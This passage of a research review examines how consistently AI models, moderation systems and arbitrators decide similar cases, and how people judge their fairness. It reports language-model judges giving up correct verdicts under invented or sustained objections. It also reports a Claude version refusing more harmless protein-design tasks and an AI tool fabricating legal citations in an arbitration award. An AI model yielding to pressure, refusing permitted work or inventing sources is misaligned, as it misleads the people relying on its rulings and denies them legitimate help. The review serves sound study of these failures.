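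An arbitration service that tracked only how often consumers win could miss the same problem. That rate might stay steady from month to month even though many rulings would change if the service ran the system again, and a consumer who lost would care little about the overall rate.

Instructions also affected the verdicts. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first, the total fell by only half a point, but 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the default instructions, 6.7 percentage points more than reruns alone would explain. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, reruns changed only 2% to 7% of outcomes. But under the default criteria, dropping the reasoning also raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%.

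Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judge models ten times at temperature zero and found that the rate at which verdicts changed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable combination of judge and test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 4.9% on one test, but the changes were confined to roughly an eighth of the comparisons, where the rate was about 40%. As in Yorke's experiment, the overall results were steadier than the individual verdicts. Gemini ranked the same models in the top positions every time, although two noisier judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs.

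Small models at higher temperatures are less consistent. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of similarly good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the most common verdict. GPT-4o-mini also tended to prefer whichever answer came first, choosing it most often on 21 of the 29 tasks.

Two different models acting as judge disagree more than one model does across repeated runs. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge in Yorke's experiment changed 38.3% of the outcomes, although the total moved by only 0.18 points. Kappa between the two judges was 0.44, compared with 0.76 between unchanged runs of GPT-4.1.

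Language models change their verdicts much more often when someone disputes them. *Jagged Judges* tested nine frontier models on questions such as whether a text was unsafe, toxic or written by AI. Each model changed its verdict 2% to 9% of the time, averaged over repeating the question, making trivial edits to the instructions and swapping the order of arguments. Scripted objections changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the model, and objections that another language model tailored to the conversation changed 62% to 91%. The most effective first objection was an invented claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, which immediately overturned about 27% of verdicts.

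Changing a decision after an objection can be a virtue under Leventhal's correctability rule, but on tasks with a known correct answer, most of these changes moved away from it. The share was 56% to 63% when the objections were scripted and 70% when a model composed them. If an AI arbitrator behaved this way, a party who kept arguing could do better than one with the same case who accepted the first ruling.

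How consistently a model repeated its verdicts was a poor guide to whether it would keep them under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2% of its verdicts when there were no objections, the lowest rate of any model, but 44% under sustained pressure.

The researchers chose borderline items, which inflates some of these figures. In an unselected sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts that scripted objections changed was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the share that composed objections changed was about the same. The researchers did not put people under the same pressure, so human moderators might change their verdicts more or less often than the models.

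### Comparison with human judges

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates decided whether to release defendants on a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance. The researchers paired cases with similar features, such as the offence and the defendant's age. Most magistrates made the same decision in 60% to 80% of similar pairs from their own caseloads. When the two cases came from different magistrates, the decisions matched only about 55% of the time.

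Each magistrate was fairly predictable. The researchers set aside the 18% of cases that none of their simple models could explain. In the rest, they could reproduce at least 85% of the decisions of 17 magistrates with a short series of yes-or-no questions. But the magistrates followed different patterns. For one pair, models of their decisions disagreed in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. A defendant's prospects depended heavily on which magistrate heard the case, just as a biologist's chance of getting an answer depends on which chatbot they ask.

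GPT-5.5 made the same decision all five times on 92.5% of Kanke's combinations. Comparing that with the 60% to 80% doesn't show that language models are more consistent than judges, because Kanke repeated identical requests, whereas no two defendants were identical. For example, the court data listed two cases as the same class of family assault, although one was much more violent and the magistrate denied a personal bond in that case because of the violence. Some of the apparent inconsistency was therefore a proper response to facts missing from the data.

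The percentages also need a better baseline than the 50% expected from guessing, which Manchanda and colleagues use. Magistrates denied a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases, so two decisions picked at random from the whole dataset would match about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). The right baseline depends on how often each magistrate grants personal bonds, but agreement of 60% to 80% is less impressive than the comparison with 50% suggests.

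Missing facts make the magistrates look less consistent than they are, and a lopsided mix of decisions makes them look more consistent than they are. A noise audit of both judges and models would give a fairer comparison.

### Why decisions change

Random sampling is the best-established cause of inconsistent decisions. In Larsen's experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 for the same requests increased the average flip rate over five runs from 7.8% to 19.4%.

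The reason decisions still change at temperature zero is less clear. Qwen 2.5, one of the models Larsen tested, produced identical text in all five runs for only 17.6% of requests. The usual explanation is that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on which other requests they are processing at the same time. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then differ too. Larsen and Ayyagari both propose this explanation, but neither isolated it from other possible causes.

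Borderline cases are less stable. Yorke used a separate run to measure how strongly GPT-4.1 preferred one answer to the other. Rerunning the comparison changed 43% of the outcomes that had been ties in that run, but only about 5% of those with the widest margins. Similarly, the verdicts in *Jagged Judges* that changed most under pressure tended to be those on which the nine models had initially disagreed. These are correlations, but they have a simple explanation, which is that a small random change can reverse a decision only if the case is already close.

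Similarly, Larsen found that models were less stable on the requests they complied with more often. This is weaker evidence because the pattern is partly arithmetic. When a model refuses almost everything, any request it sometimes answers will count as unstable.

The evidence that vague rules make models less consistent is indirect. Larsen suggests that decisions on copyright requests were unstable because it is unclear when reproducing a text does harm, whereas training probably gives models clear guidance on self-harm. The Thai bar examiners' disagreement shows that a gap in a rule can also divide people. But Larsen did not vary the clarity of any rule, and the two groups of requests may differ in other ways. For example, decisions on requests containing warning words such as "bomb" or "kill" tended to be more stable, perhaps because the words themselves trigger a refusal. A direct test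 would give one model the same requests under a vague rule and a precise rule and compare the flip rates.

Separate safety filters probably account for some of the differences between services. Weidener and colleagues sent the models 15 requests for plainly dangerous biological help, and every refusal by a Claude model came from a content filter outside the model. In the main test, 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals were categorized as safety policy refusals. The researchers infer that these refusals came more from the service around the model than from the model's case-by-case reasoning.

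*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused to score the pseudo-science in all 15 runs through its website. Through the developer interface (API), the same version never refused and returned a score of 25 every time. The route to the model therefore affected the decision, but the website may have used a filter, hidden instructions, or both.

*Jagged Judges* showed that conversation history affects verdicts by keeping the disputed item the same and adding only objections. It tested models as judges, so the effect on refusals could be larger or smaller.

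Updates can change decisions too. Weidener and colleagues gave successive versions of Claude Opus the same protein-design tasks, some involving harmless human proteins and others toxins or dangerous pathogens. In version 4.7, the gap between the refusal rates for the dangerous and harmless tasks was 65% smaller than in earlier versions. Since the new version was no better at catching the dangerous tasks, it must have refused more of the harmless ones. In the pseudo-science test, GPT-5.2 Chat refused in none of its 20 runs, while its predecessor refused in 3 of 20 in one round. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

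These comparisons show that decisions changed between versions, but not whether the companies had altered the model, the filter or the rules. Users know even less. If Ruth and Omar sent the same question a week apart and only Ruth got an answer, neither could tell from the responses whether the chatbot had changed in the meantime or the decision had varied by chance.

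## What happens when content moderation treats similar posts differently?

Chatbot users seldom see each other's conversations, but most social media posts are public. An author whose post was removed can look for similar posts that are still up, and people who earn money from their posts have good reason to.

For *I'm not sure what difference is between their content and mine*, Ma and Kou (2022) interviewed 21 YouTube creators who earned advertising income, had experienced moderation, and had between about 2,000 and 497,000 subscribers. YouTube makes most of its moderation decisions with software, and people review some of them on appeal, so the interviews are largely about automated moderation. Many complaints were about "limited ads", a label that leaves a video online but removes most of its advertising income.

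### What creators compare

One interviewee, a Black woman with about 52,000 subscribers, made fitness videos and often lost the adverts on them. She had not heard women in the same field with more than a million subscribers complain about this. Because many YouTubers do complain when they lose adverts, she concluded that YouTube was not restricting these women's videos. The only difference she could see between her channel and theirs was "the person itself", and she wondered whether race played a part.

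Her reasoning was sensible, but she could not check it. The larger creators may have lost adverts without mentioning it, or had someone to fix the problem. A creator with 5,700 subscribers said that channels with more than 100,000 usually get a partner manager, who can put them in touch with YouTube staff. He had to ask bigger creators to pass on his questions, and some refused. So even if the software treated every video alike, large channels could have fewer lasting penalties because they can get mistakes corrected.

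Other interviewees compared YouTube's decisions about their own videos. One had streamed his published videos around the clock for two months when YouTube warned him that the stream broke its guidelines. The same videos were still earning money on his channel. Another lost adverts on a video about a Second World War game and blamed the word "Hitler" in the captions. Yet a video in which he had forgotten to censor nudity kept its adverts and had almost a million views. He cited this as proof that the software was "absolutely terrible", even though he had profited from the software's mistake.

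This differs from the lottery ticket experiment described earlier, in which bias troubled people only when it worked against them. Perhaps undeserved leniency bothered these creators because YouTube had also penalised them for videos they thought harmless, so each lenient decision made the penalties look more arbitrary.

Conflicting reasons had a similar effect. YouTube told a comedian that it had removed his video as a scam. He complained repeatedly on Twitter, and four days later the support team emailed to say that the video was intended to incite violence or dangerous illegal activities. He already thought the removal was unfair, and the second explanation made it seem worse to him.

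Some interviewees responded by investigating. In 2020, a science creator and her peers all lost adverts on videos about COVID-19 within a week or two. They compared notes, concluded that naming the disease was the trigger, and used euphemisms until YouTube changed its policy. Another creator used a second account to find out which of his videos were hidden by "restricted mode", a filter for potentially mature content. These people stayed on YouTube because their income depended on it, so their continued use is poor evidence that they accepted its decisions.

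The interviews show how creators come to see moderation as unfair, but not how common that view is. Ma and Kou recruited only people whom YouTube had moderated, and found some of them through their public complaints. They also didn't interview creators on a platform that was equally strict but more consistent.

### How far automated systems disagree

Creators usually cannot tell whether a platform treated two videos differently, or whether the difference was justified. Researchers can test this more directly by giving the same text to several systems.

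Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, studied how much a moderation model's decisions depend on chance in training. They trained one language model 40 times on the same data to recognise toxic text, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published reference model. On 34.2% of the test texts, at least two of these versions disagreed. For a second model, with 16 versions, the figure was 23.9%.

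Gomez and colleagues overstate the problem when they compare this to a judge who decides 34% of cases by flipping a coin. Like the flip rate, the 34% figure grows with the number of versions compared. Two randomly chosen versions of the first model disagreed on only 8.3% of texts, and on a typical disputed text about 86% of the versions agreed. Researchers had also designed several of the datasets to be difficult, so ordinary posts would probably cause less disagreement. But the versions sometimes disagreed even on texts that human annotators had all labelled the same way.

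This kind of multiplicity barely changed fairness ratings in the survey by Meyer and colleagues. Users who compare posts will not see it while a platform uses a single version of its model, but they could if the platform retrained the model or if they posted the same text on two platforms.

Services from different companies can disagree much more. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services in 2024 with more than five million queries. The table shows the results for 50,000 online comments, half of them toxic. The last column, calculated from the other two, measures strictness.

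| Service | Acceptable comments flagged | Toxic comments missed | All comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 50% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 78% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 46% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 46% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 41% |

Amazon's and Microsoft's services flagged almost the same share of comments, but Microsoft's made about three times as many mistakes. A platform that knew only the share flagged could not tell them apart. Google's service flagged many more comments of both kinds than Perspective did, and the two must have classified at least 37% of the comments differently.

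Some of the errors may come from the cut-off score the researchers chose. The services return scores, and each platform chooses the score at which it hides or removes a comment. On another dataset, of mostly veiled hate speech, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and flagged only 1.2% of the others. A lower cut-off would have caught more hate speech but also flagged more acceptable texts.

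The audit also used matched pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they named a minority group or the corresponding majority. The researchers made 25,738 pairs from templates and 9,190 from human-written texts. Words for most minorities raised the hate score, though often only slightly. The word "gay" had an unusually large effect, with an average difference of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ label. Words for Latino people tended to lower the score slightly. OpenAI's service appeared to be the least biased.

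Relying on such words can penalise the people a hate speech rule is meant to protect. In a sample of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them toxic, Google's service flagged 385. Hartmann and colleagues also found that the services often flagged slurs that members of a group had reclaimed, as well as replies to hate speech.

Reclaimed slurs make it harder to say which posts are alike. A slur can be friendly from a member of the group it refers to and abusive from anyone else, so the speaker's identity is sometimes a relevant difference. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) reports that four language models sometimes changed their hate speech decisions when the researchers added clues to the speaker's ethnicity. The paper treats this as a sign of brittleness and bias, which it would be for a post whose meaning doesn't depend on the speaker, such as a complaint about the weather. But a moderator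 who ignored the speaker's identity when judging a slur could give the same ruling to posts that use the same words and mean different things.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems, including general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences. In 958,500 of them, "all" or "some" preceded the name of one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, sometimes with a call to act against the group. The rest were positive or neutral. The systems' average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service.

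Those averages do not show how often the systems would reach different decisions, because the companies' scales may not be comparable and a platform could set a higher cut-off for Mistral's service. Comparing each system's scores across groups is more informative. OpenAI's moderation service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average of 0.814 and those about "woke people" 0.417. Perspective's averages were 0.588 and 0.508. OpenAI's service was therefore harsher than Perspective on attacks on Christians but more lenient on attacks on "woke people". Much of this difference would probably count as pattern noise in a noise audit, although OpenAI's scores were also more spread out in general.

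Each of these systems may have been following its own rules. Hate speech policies commonly protect religion but often leave out political outlook. Fasching and Lelkes gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, to see how each would classify posts without one. Their results therefore combine differences between rules with inconsistency in applying the same rule. The models might agree more closely if a platform gave them all its written policy.

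Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, similarly attribute differences between models to censorship in deployed systems, not to safety training alone. If that is right, a platform could change its moderation decisions by switching to a different version of what is nominally the same model.

### Does procedure outweigh outcome?

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) reports results that seem to contradict the claim that people care more about fair procedures than favourable outcomes. The researchers showed 93 Facebook users in the United States four decisions each, attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of users. The posts came from a set of nine that people strongly disagreed about, on subjects such as vaccines and electoral fraud, and the researchers chose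 at random whether each post had stayed up.

Participants rated each process on five questions, including whether it could be trusted and whether it should have the authority to decide. Total scores could differ by up to 20 points. Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms and 1.68 higher than juries. The difference between experts and contractors was smaller and not statistically significant. Agreement with the decision mattered far more, accounting for a difference of about 7.4 points between people who agreed least and most.

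However, the experiment did not fully test the claim. Participants read only a short description of who had made the decision. They did not get a hearing and were not told whether the decision-maker had treated similar posts alike. An algorithm or a jury could be careful or careless, so the label is a weak substitute for a fair procedure. One of the five measures was also satisfaction with how the decision was handled, which would naturally depend on whether participants agreed with it. But agreement had similar effects on the other four measures, so the satisfaction measure cannot explain the whole result.

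The choice of posts probably also made the outcome matter more. Pan and colleagues picked posts that divided people, whereas most moderation decisions concern less controversial material, such as spam. The participants were also bystanders with nothing to gain. Researchers usually use "outcome favourability" to mean something closer to getting one's own video back than to agreeing that a post about electoral fraud should come down.

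The results do suggest that appearing neutral is not enough to make a decision-maker legitimate. When participants compared the four processes directly, 51% chose the algorithm as the most impartial, but only 30% chose it as the most trustworthy, and 34% chose it as the least trustworthy. Those who distrusted it mostly said that it lacked human understanding or performed badly. Convincing users that software applies the same rule to everyone may therefore do little to persuade them that it understands their posts.

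People also seemed to prefer decisions by groups. About 42% of participants said in some form that several moderators would be more trustworthy or impartial than one, and many worried that a lone contractor would follow personal beliefs. This is indirect evidence that they care about consistency, because similar cases may get different decisions when the outcome depends on which contractor reviews them.

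In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) came closer to testing specific features of a procedure. They asked 2,936 US adults to report an offensive post using one of 54 versions of a reporting form. The versions differed in how precisely people had to classify the offence, how much of the platform's guidelines they saw, whether they could explain their objection in a text box, and whether the form said a person or a bot would review the report.

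Participants then rated consistency, transparency and voice, with one question for each. Showing the guidelines made the process seem more transparent, and offering a text box gave people a stronger sense of voice. Shim and Jhaver had also predicted that guidelines, detailed categories and a bot reviewer would make the process seem more consistent, and that a text box would make it seem less consistent by giving reviewers more discretion. They report no such effects on consistency in their main conclusions.

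Participants rated whether the platform would review reports in the same way regardless of who sent them. A form was unlikely to have much effect on this rating, because participants had sent only one report and never learned the result. They could see a text box, but they had no way to check whether reviews were consistent. When asked what would increase their confidence, some wanted to know how reviews worked and whether the reviewers were politically neutral.

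Because no participant received a decision, the experiment cannot show whether voice or transparency outweighs the outcome. Together, the two studies suggest that whether people agree with a decision matters more than the kind of body that makes it. Similarly, in the resource allocation experiment by Esch and colleagues, a favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of trust. It is still unclear whether a fair hearing or proof of equal treatment could make up for an unwelcome moderation decision.

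### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024. When a platform restricts a post because it considers the post illegal or against its terms, the Act normally requires it to send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. This duty applies whether the platform removes the post, makes it less visible, cuts off payments or suspends the account. Some of the YouTube creators interviewed in 2021 had to discover such restrictions for themselves.

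The statement must identify the facts behind the decision and the law or rule that the platform applied. It must also disclose any use of software to find the post or make the decision, and explain how the author can challenge the decision. These requirements would have given the comedian a firmer basis for disputing the claim that his video was a scam. But a platform can cover every required point in standard phrases that tell the author little. *Defaulting to boilerplate answers, they didn't engage in a genuine conversation* (Ma and Kou, 2023), a study of 28 YouTubers, is named after such replies.

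All but the smallest platforms must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. People who reported a post can complain if the platform leaves it up. Platforms must handle complaints without discriminating or acting arbitrarily, and they may not let software alone decide the result. Users therefore get a say only after the first decision, whereas the research on voice mostly concerns being heard before a decision.

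Users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with the body in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement, and either side can still go to court. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees, while a user who loses usually does not have to cover the platform's costs.

None of these rights entitles users to know how the platform treated similar posts. Larger platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public database, which lets researchers count decisions by type and by rule. But the database does not include the posts, so outsiders cannot use it to find similar posts that received different decisions. Platforms also issue these statements only when they act against a post, so there is no statement explaining why a similar post stayed up.

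### What reversals show

Platforms often reverse their decisions. Ma and Kou mention in their earlier paper that YouTube had overturned more than 2.2 million mistaken copyright claims, which had already diverted some of the creators' advertising income. Such figures mainly measure accuracy rather than consistency, and they cover only the decisions that people challenged.

Suppose 1,000 people post the same joke, the rules allow it, and the platform removes it every time. If 100 of them appeal and win, the reversal rate is 100%, even though the original decisions were perfectly consistent. The appeals create an inconsistency, because 100 copies of the joke are now online and 900 are not. There is an 18% chance that the platform treated two randomly chosen authors differently. The platform has become more accurate but less consistent, and it could fix this only by restoring the other 900 posts.

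A low reversal rate is no more reassuring. A platform that removed half of the jokes at random and rejected every appeal would have a reversal rate of zero. Authors who expect to lose may not appeal, so the figures omit their cases. A reversal does not always mean the first decision was wrong, since the author may have supplied new facts, the rule may have changed, or two reviewers may have disagreed about a borderline post.

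A noise audit would measure consistency more directly if it included posts the platform had left up. The platform could also check whether each successful appeal changed what happened to similar posts.

Removing an inconsistency does not necessarily restore trust either. Tubefilter's *Did CoryxKenshin catch YouTube's content moderation team playing favorites?* describes a dispute over two videos that contained the same footage from a horror game. YouTube cleared the video by Williams, the Black creator behind the CoryxKenshin channel, only after it emerged that Markiplier, a creator who is not Black, had used the footage too. Williams asked YouTube why his video had needed that comparison. YouTube then age-restricted both videos.

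Both creators now had the same decision, which was stricter than before. Williams thought YouTube had matched the decisions only to avoid the appearance of favouritism. He hesitated to accuse it of discrimination, but still felt that it scrutinised his channel more closely than those of gamers who were not Black.

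## When do people accept an AI ruling on a dispute?

When YouTube rules on a video, it applies its own policy to its own user. An arbitrator is an outsider whose decision, called an award, both sides have agreed to obey, often in a contract signed long before the dispute. The losing side's willingness to accept the award may depend on how the arbitrator reached it.

Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that administers arbitrations, has offered an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes. The tool is limited to two-party cases argued entirely in documents, and both parties must choose to use it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first tool that a major arbitration institution has used to generate awards.

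There appears to be no published research on how the parties to a dispute feel about an AI ruling on it. The best evidence comes from experiments that test reactions to AI decisions directly, by having people read about invented court cases, official decisions or hiring systems. These experiments vary who decides and by what procedure, but none varies whether similar cases get the same result.

### From submissions to an award

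According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the developers trained the AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples.

Suppose a roofing contractor claims $40,000 for extra work, and the building's owner replies that the contract required written approval for any extras. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a web page for prospective users, describes how such a case would proceed:

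1. The contractor and the owner each submit a position statement, their evidence and the legal authorities they rely on.
2. The tool summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm the summaries or edit them.
3. The tool produces an overview of the case, with each side's position, the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on it, and their comments go to a human arbitrator.
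4. The tool prepares summaries of the key issues, which the arbitrator can edit, and then analyses those issues. The arbitrator can give it feedback on the analysis.
5. The tool drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, makes any changes and issues the final version.

The position statements and comments let both sides present their views before the decision. The summaries also let the parties check whether the tool has interpreted their arguments correctly, an opportunity human arbitrators seldom offer. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, suggests that the process may be even more transparent than the association's usual arbitrations.

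The parties see less of the reasoning, because they never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award. Suppose the owner approved the extra work by text message. If the tool leaves the message out of its summary, the contractor can point this out. If the summary includes the message but the later analysis wrongly rules out a text as written approval, the contractor will learn of the mistake only from the award, if at all. Courts seldom overturn an award for a legal mistake, so in practice only the human arbitrator can correct it.

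Parties do not usually see a human arbitrator's notes or drafts either, but the secrecy matters more here because they cannot tell whether the arbitrator weighed the case or just signed what the tool wrote. The association advertises "100% human judgment" and says a human arbitrator always decides the outcome.

### How much parties have used it

The American Arbitration Association claims that early results from its AI arbitration tool show cases finishing 20–25% faster and costing at least 35% less. A May briefing from Quinn Emanuel reports that the tool had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The briefing also quotes the association's savings figures, so they probably came from tests or from very few cases. For comparison, businesses filed almost 12,000 cases against each other with the association in 2025.

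The association does not appear to have published how often its arbitrators revise the drafts or how satisfied the parties are. Travers Smith, another law firm, notes that parties would be interested to know whether the human reviewers confirmed or overturned the AI's decisions. The closest evidence on satisfaction is the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), which reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. That finding is about professionals, not parties whose disputes the tool has decided, and professionals who already trusted AI may have been more inclined to start using it.

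Even good satisfaction figures would be hard to generalise, because two construction companies that both choose the tool have accepted it in advance. Travers Smith thinks insurance and consumer contracts would be natural areas for expansion, but consumers might then "choose" the tool only through a clause they never read.

One of the association's executives also promised "consistent, transparent results". Language models acting as judges can change their verdicts when someone reruns the same case, so the promise needs a test, and the association does not seem to have published one. The association sells a Resolution Simulator, which predicts a non-binding outcome from one side's submission. A party may be able to make a crude check of consistency by submitting the same file twice and comparing the results.

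### Human and AI judges compared

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested whether Americans think an AI judge is less fair than a human one. In their first experiment, 1,710 people each read one story about a man who lost his case. Depending on the version, he was seeking a refund through arbitration for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter.

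The researchers varied three other things. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and the story described both as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not, and if the algorithm was deciding, he spoke at the hearing to a computer that transcribed his words. The decision was either too complex to describe simply or interpretable, meaning that anyone could follow it through a flowchart and see how a different fact would have changed it.

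On a seven-point scale, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points, and interpretability raised them by 0.31. A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, gave similar results. People rated the algorithm's procedure 0.58 points less fair than the human's, a hearing added 0.29 points, and interpretability added 0.30.

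An algorithm that offered both a hearing and an interpretable decision therefore scored about as well as a human judge who offered neither. The researchers call this "algorithmic offsetting". This result does not mean that either feature narrowed the gap between a human and an algorithm following the same procedure. The table shows average ratings in the second experiment, calculated from the researchers' regression results.

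| Judge | No hearing | Hearing | Not interpretable | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |
| Difference, before rounding | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Both features helped the human judge at least as much as the algorithm. The gap between the two was slightly larger with the features than without them, although chance could explain the increase. An AI system can offset the gap only where it can offer something that human judges do not, such as a hearing in a dispute worth less than a human hearing would cost. Many small claims may be disputes of this kind.

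Chen and colleagues also asked why people preferred the human judge. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a chance to speak accounted for only 2%. If this is right, good test results might increase acceptance of an AI judge more than a sympathetic manner would. But the researchers measured these beliefs and did not vary them experimentally, and their estimates rest on strong assumptions that nobody can check. For example, someone who dislikes the idea of an AI judge may rate it lower on every question, including accuracy.

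The kind of case affected perceived fairness more than the kind of judge did. When a human decided, the refund arbitration averaged 3.59 for fairness, compared with 4.63 for bail and 4.97 for sentencing. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may think private arbitration is less fair than a public court. Readers may also have sympathised more with the customer, who had photographed the smudge, than with the bank robber. If people do distrust arbitration itself, getting them to accept an AI arbitrator means overcoming that distrust as well as their doubts about AI.

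### Reasons that fit the case

In these experiments, a decision counted as interpretable if somebody could work it out, and the researchers deliberately did not test whether John received a reason. Henning and Langenbach (2024) did test reasons in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three decisions by public authorities, about an asylum seeker's request to move near his sister, a child's place at a bilingual daycare centre, and a student's application for a master's degree. Some participants read that a human had decided, and others that the process was automated.

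Each participant also saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- **None:** only the outcome.
- **Placebo:** a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations.
- **Abstract rule:** the criteria for the decision, without applying them to the person.
- **Causal:** the criteria, and how the facts of the case led to the outcome.
- **Counterfactual:** the criteria, and how a different fact could have changed the outcome.

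People rated both human and automated decisions as fairer when the reasons addressed the individual case than when the reasons were abstract or absent. Case-specific reasons helped automated decisions more, which narrowed the gap in perceived fairness and in some cases effectively closed it. This is a stronger result than showing that such reasons can offset the disadvantage of automation, because it compares humans and machines that gave the same kind of reasons. People may assume that an official has read the file but want evidence that software has taken it into account, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

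An AI arbitrator's award should therefore explain whether the text message satisfied the approval clause, and not merely cite the contract and the governing law. Specific reasons also make inconsistency easier to detect. If the award states that a text message does not count as written approval, the contractor's lawyer can look for other awards that accepted one, though most awards are private.

The researchers wrote the explanations themselves. As with chatbot refusals, a language model's stated reason for a ruling may not be the real one, and most losing parties could not tell whether it was.

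### Adding a human reviewer

The AAA addresses public doubts mainly through its human arbitrator. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a person helps in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation but had the final say.

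Participants again rated the algorithm on its own as less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer eliminated the gap. According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice for a seminar on an earlier version of the work, the researchers varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, and even a brief review was enough.

The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. According to the seminar notice, the fairness gap was also significantly smaller among Black participants than among White ones. Perhaps people who expect human judges to be biased see less difference between a judge and an algorithm, and find a judge's approval less reassuring. This explanation is a guess, but it would fit the earlier experiments in which an authority's reputation for bias weakened the effect of a fair procedure.

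Chen and colleagues worry that organisations could use token review for what they call "human-washing", which means making a flawed automated process look legitimate by adding a person who barely examines it. For example, a judge might spend 30 seconds on each bail decision an algorithm recommends and approve them all. Defendants would get the same decisions as from the algorithm alone, including its mistakes and biases, but the public may think the process as fair as a traditional court. The court would then save money by keeping reviews short, without losing public approval.

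The danger may be smaller when people can compare reviews. Each participant in the experiment that NJB describes assessed only one kind of court, so those who read about a brief review did not see a thorough one. A defendant who learned that another judge had spent an hour on a similar case might object much more. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, suggest that the reviewer's effect may also depend on whether the human decides or only supervises. They mention an earlier lending study in which adding a human supervisor did not change how fair people thought the process was.

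Wang and colleagues cite research showing that human reviewers may defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check, and other work showing that they can make decisions less accurate when they intervene. Human review does not guarantee consistency either, because arbitrators who sign every draft pass on any inconsistency in the tool, and those who rewrite drafts freely reintroduce their disagreements with one another.

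### An award with invented citations

Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a case in which a sole arbitrator relied too much on AI. Every legal citation in the award was fake and generated by an AI tool. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026, in the first publicly reported annulment because of AI-generated reasoning.

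The court annulled the award because the arbitrator's reliance on AI had made the procedure unfair. According to Gowling WLG, the losing side had also argued that the award was contrary to public policy, and the court replied that an arbitrator's error of law was not a ground for annulment. The award might therefore have stood if the arbitrator had reached the same mistaken conclusion without AI.

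The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the court thought an award could survive if AI had played a minimal or secondary part, and it emphasized how much written reasons contribute to trust. In this case the written reasons also exposed the problem, because the parties could look up the citations and find that the sources did not exist.

As AI tools make fewer crude mistakes, written reasons will become less useful for telling whether a person made the decision. In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* (Simson, 2026), a legal journalist asks how anyone could recognise excessive reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as an invented source. An arbitrator could delegate just as much of the decision to a tool that cites only genuine sources and leave no trace in the award.

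### What job applicants choose

People might value human involvement and appeals because these correct mistakes, or because they show respect for the person. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Researchers can then estimate how much each feature affects the choices. The participants were 1,919 US job seekers and the decisions concerned hiring, so the results apply to disputes only by analogy.

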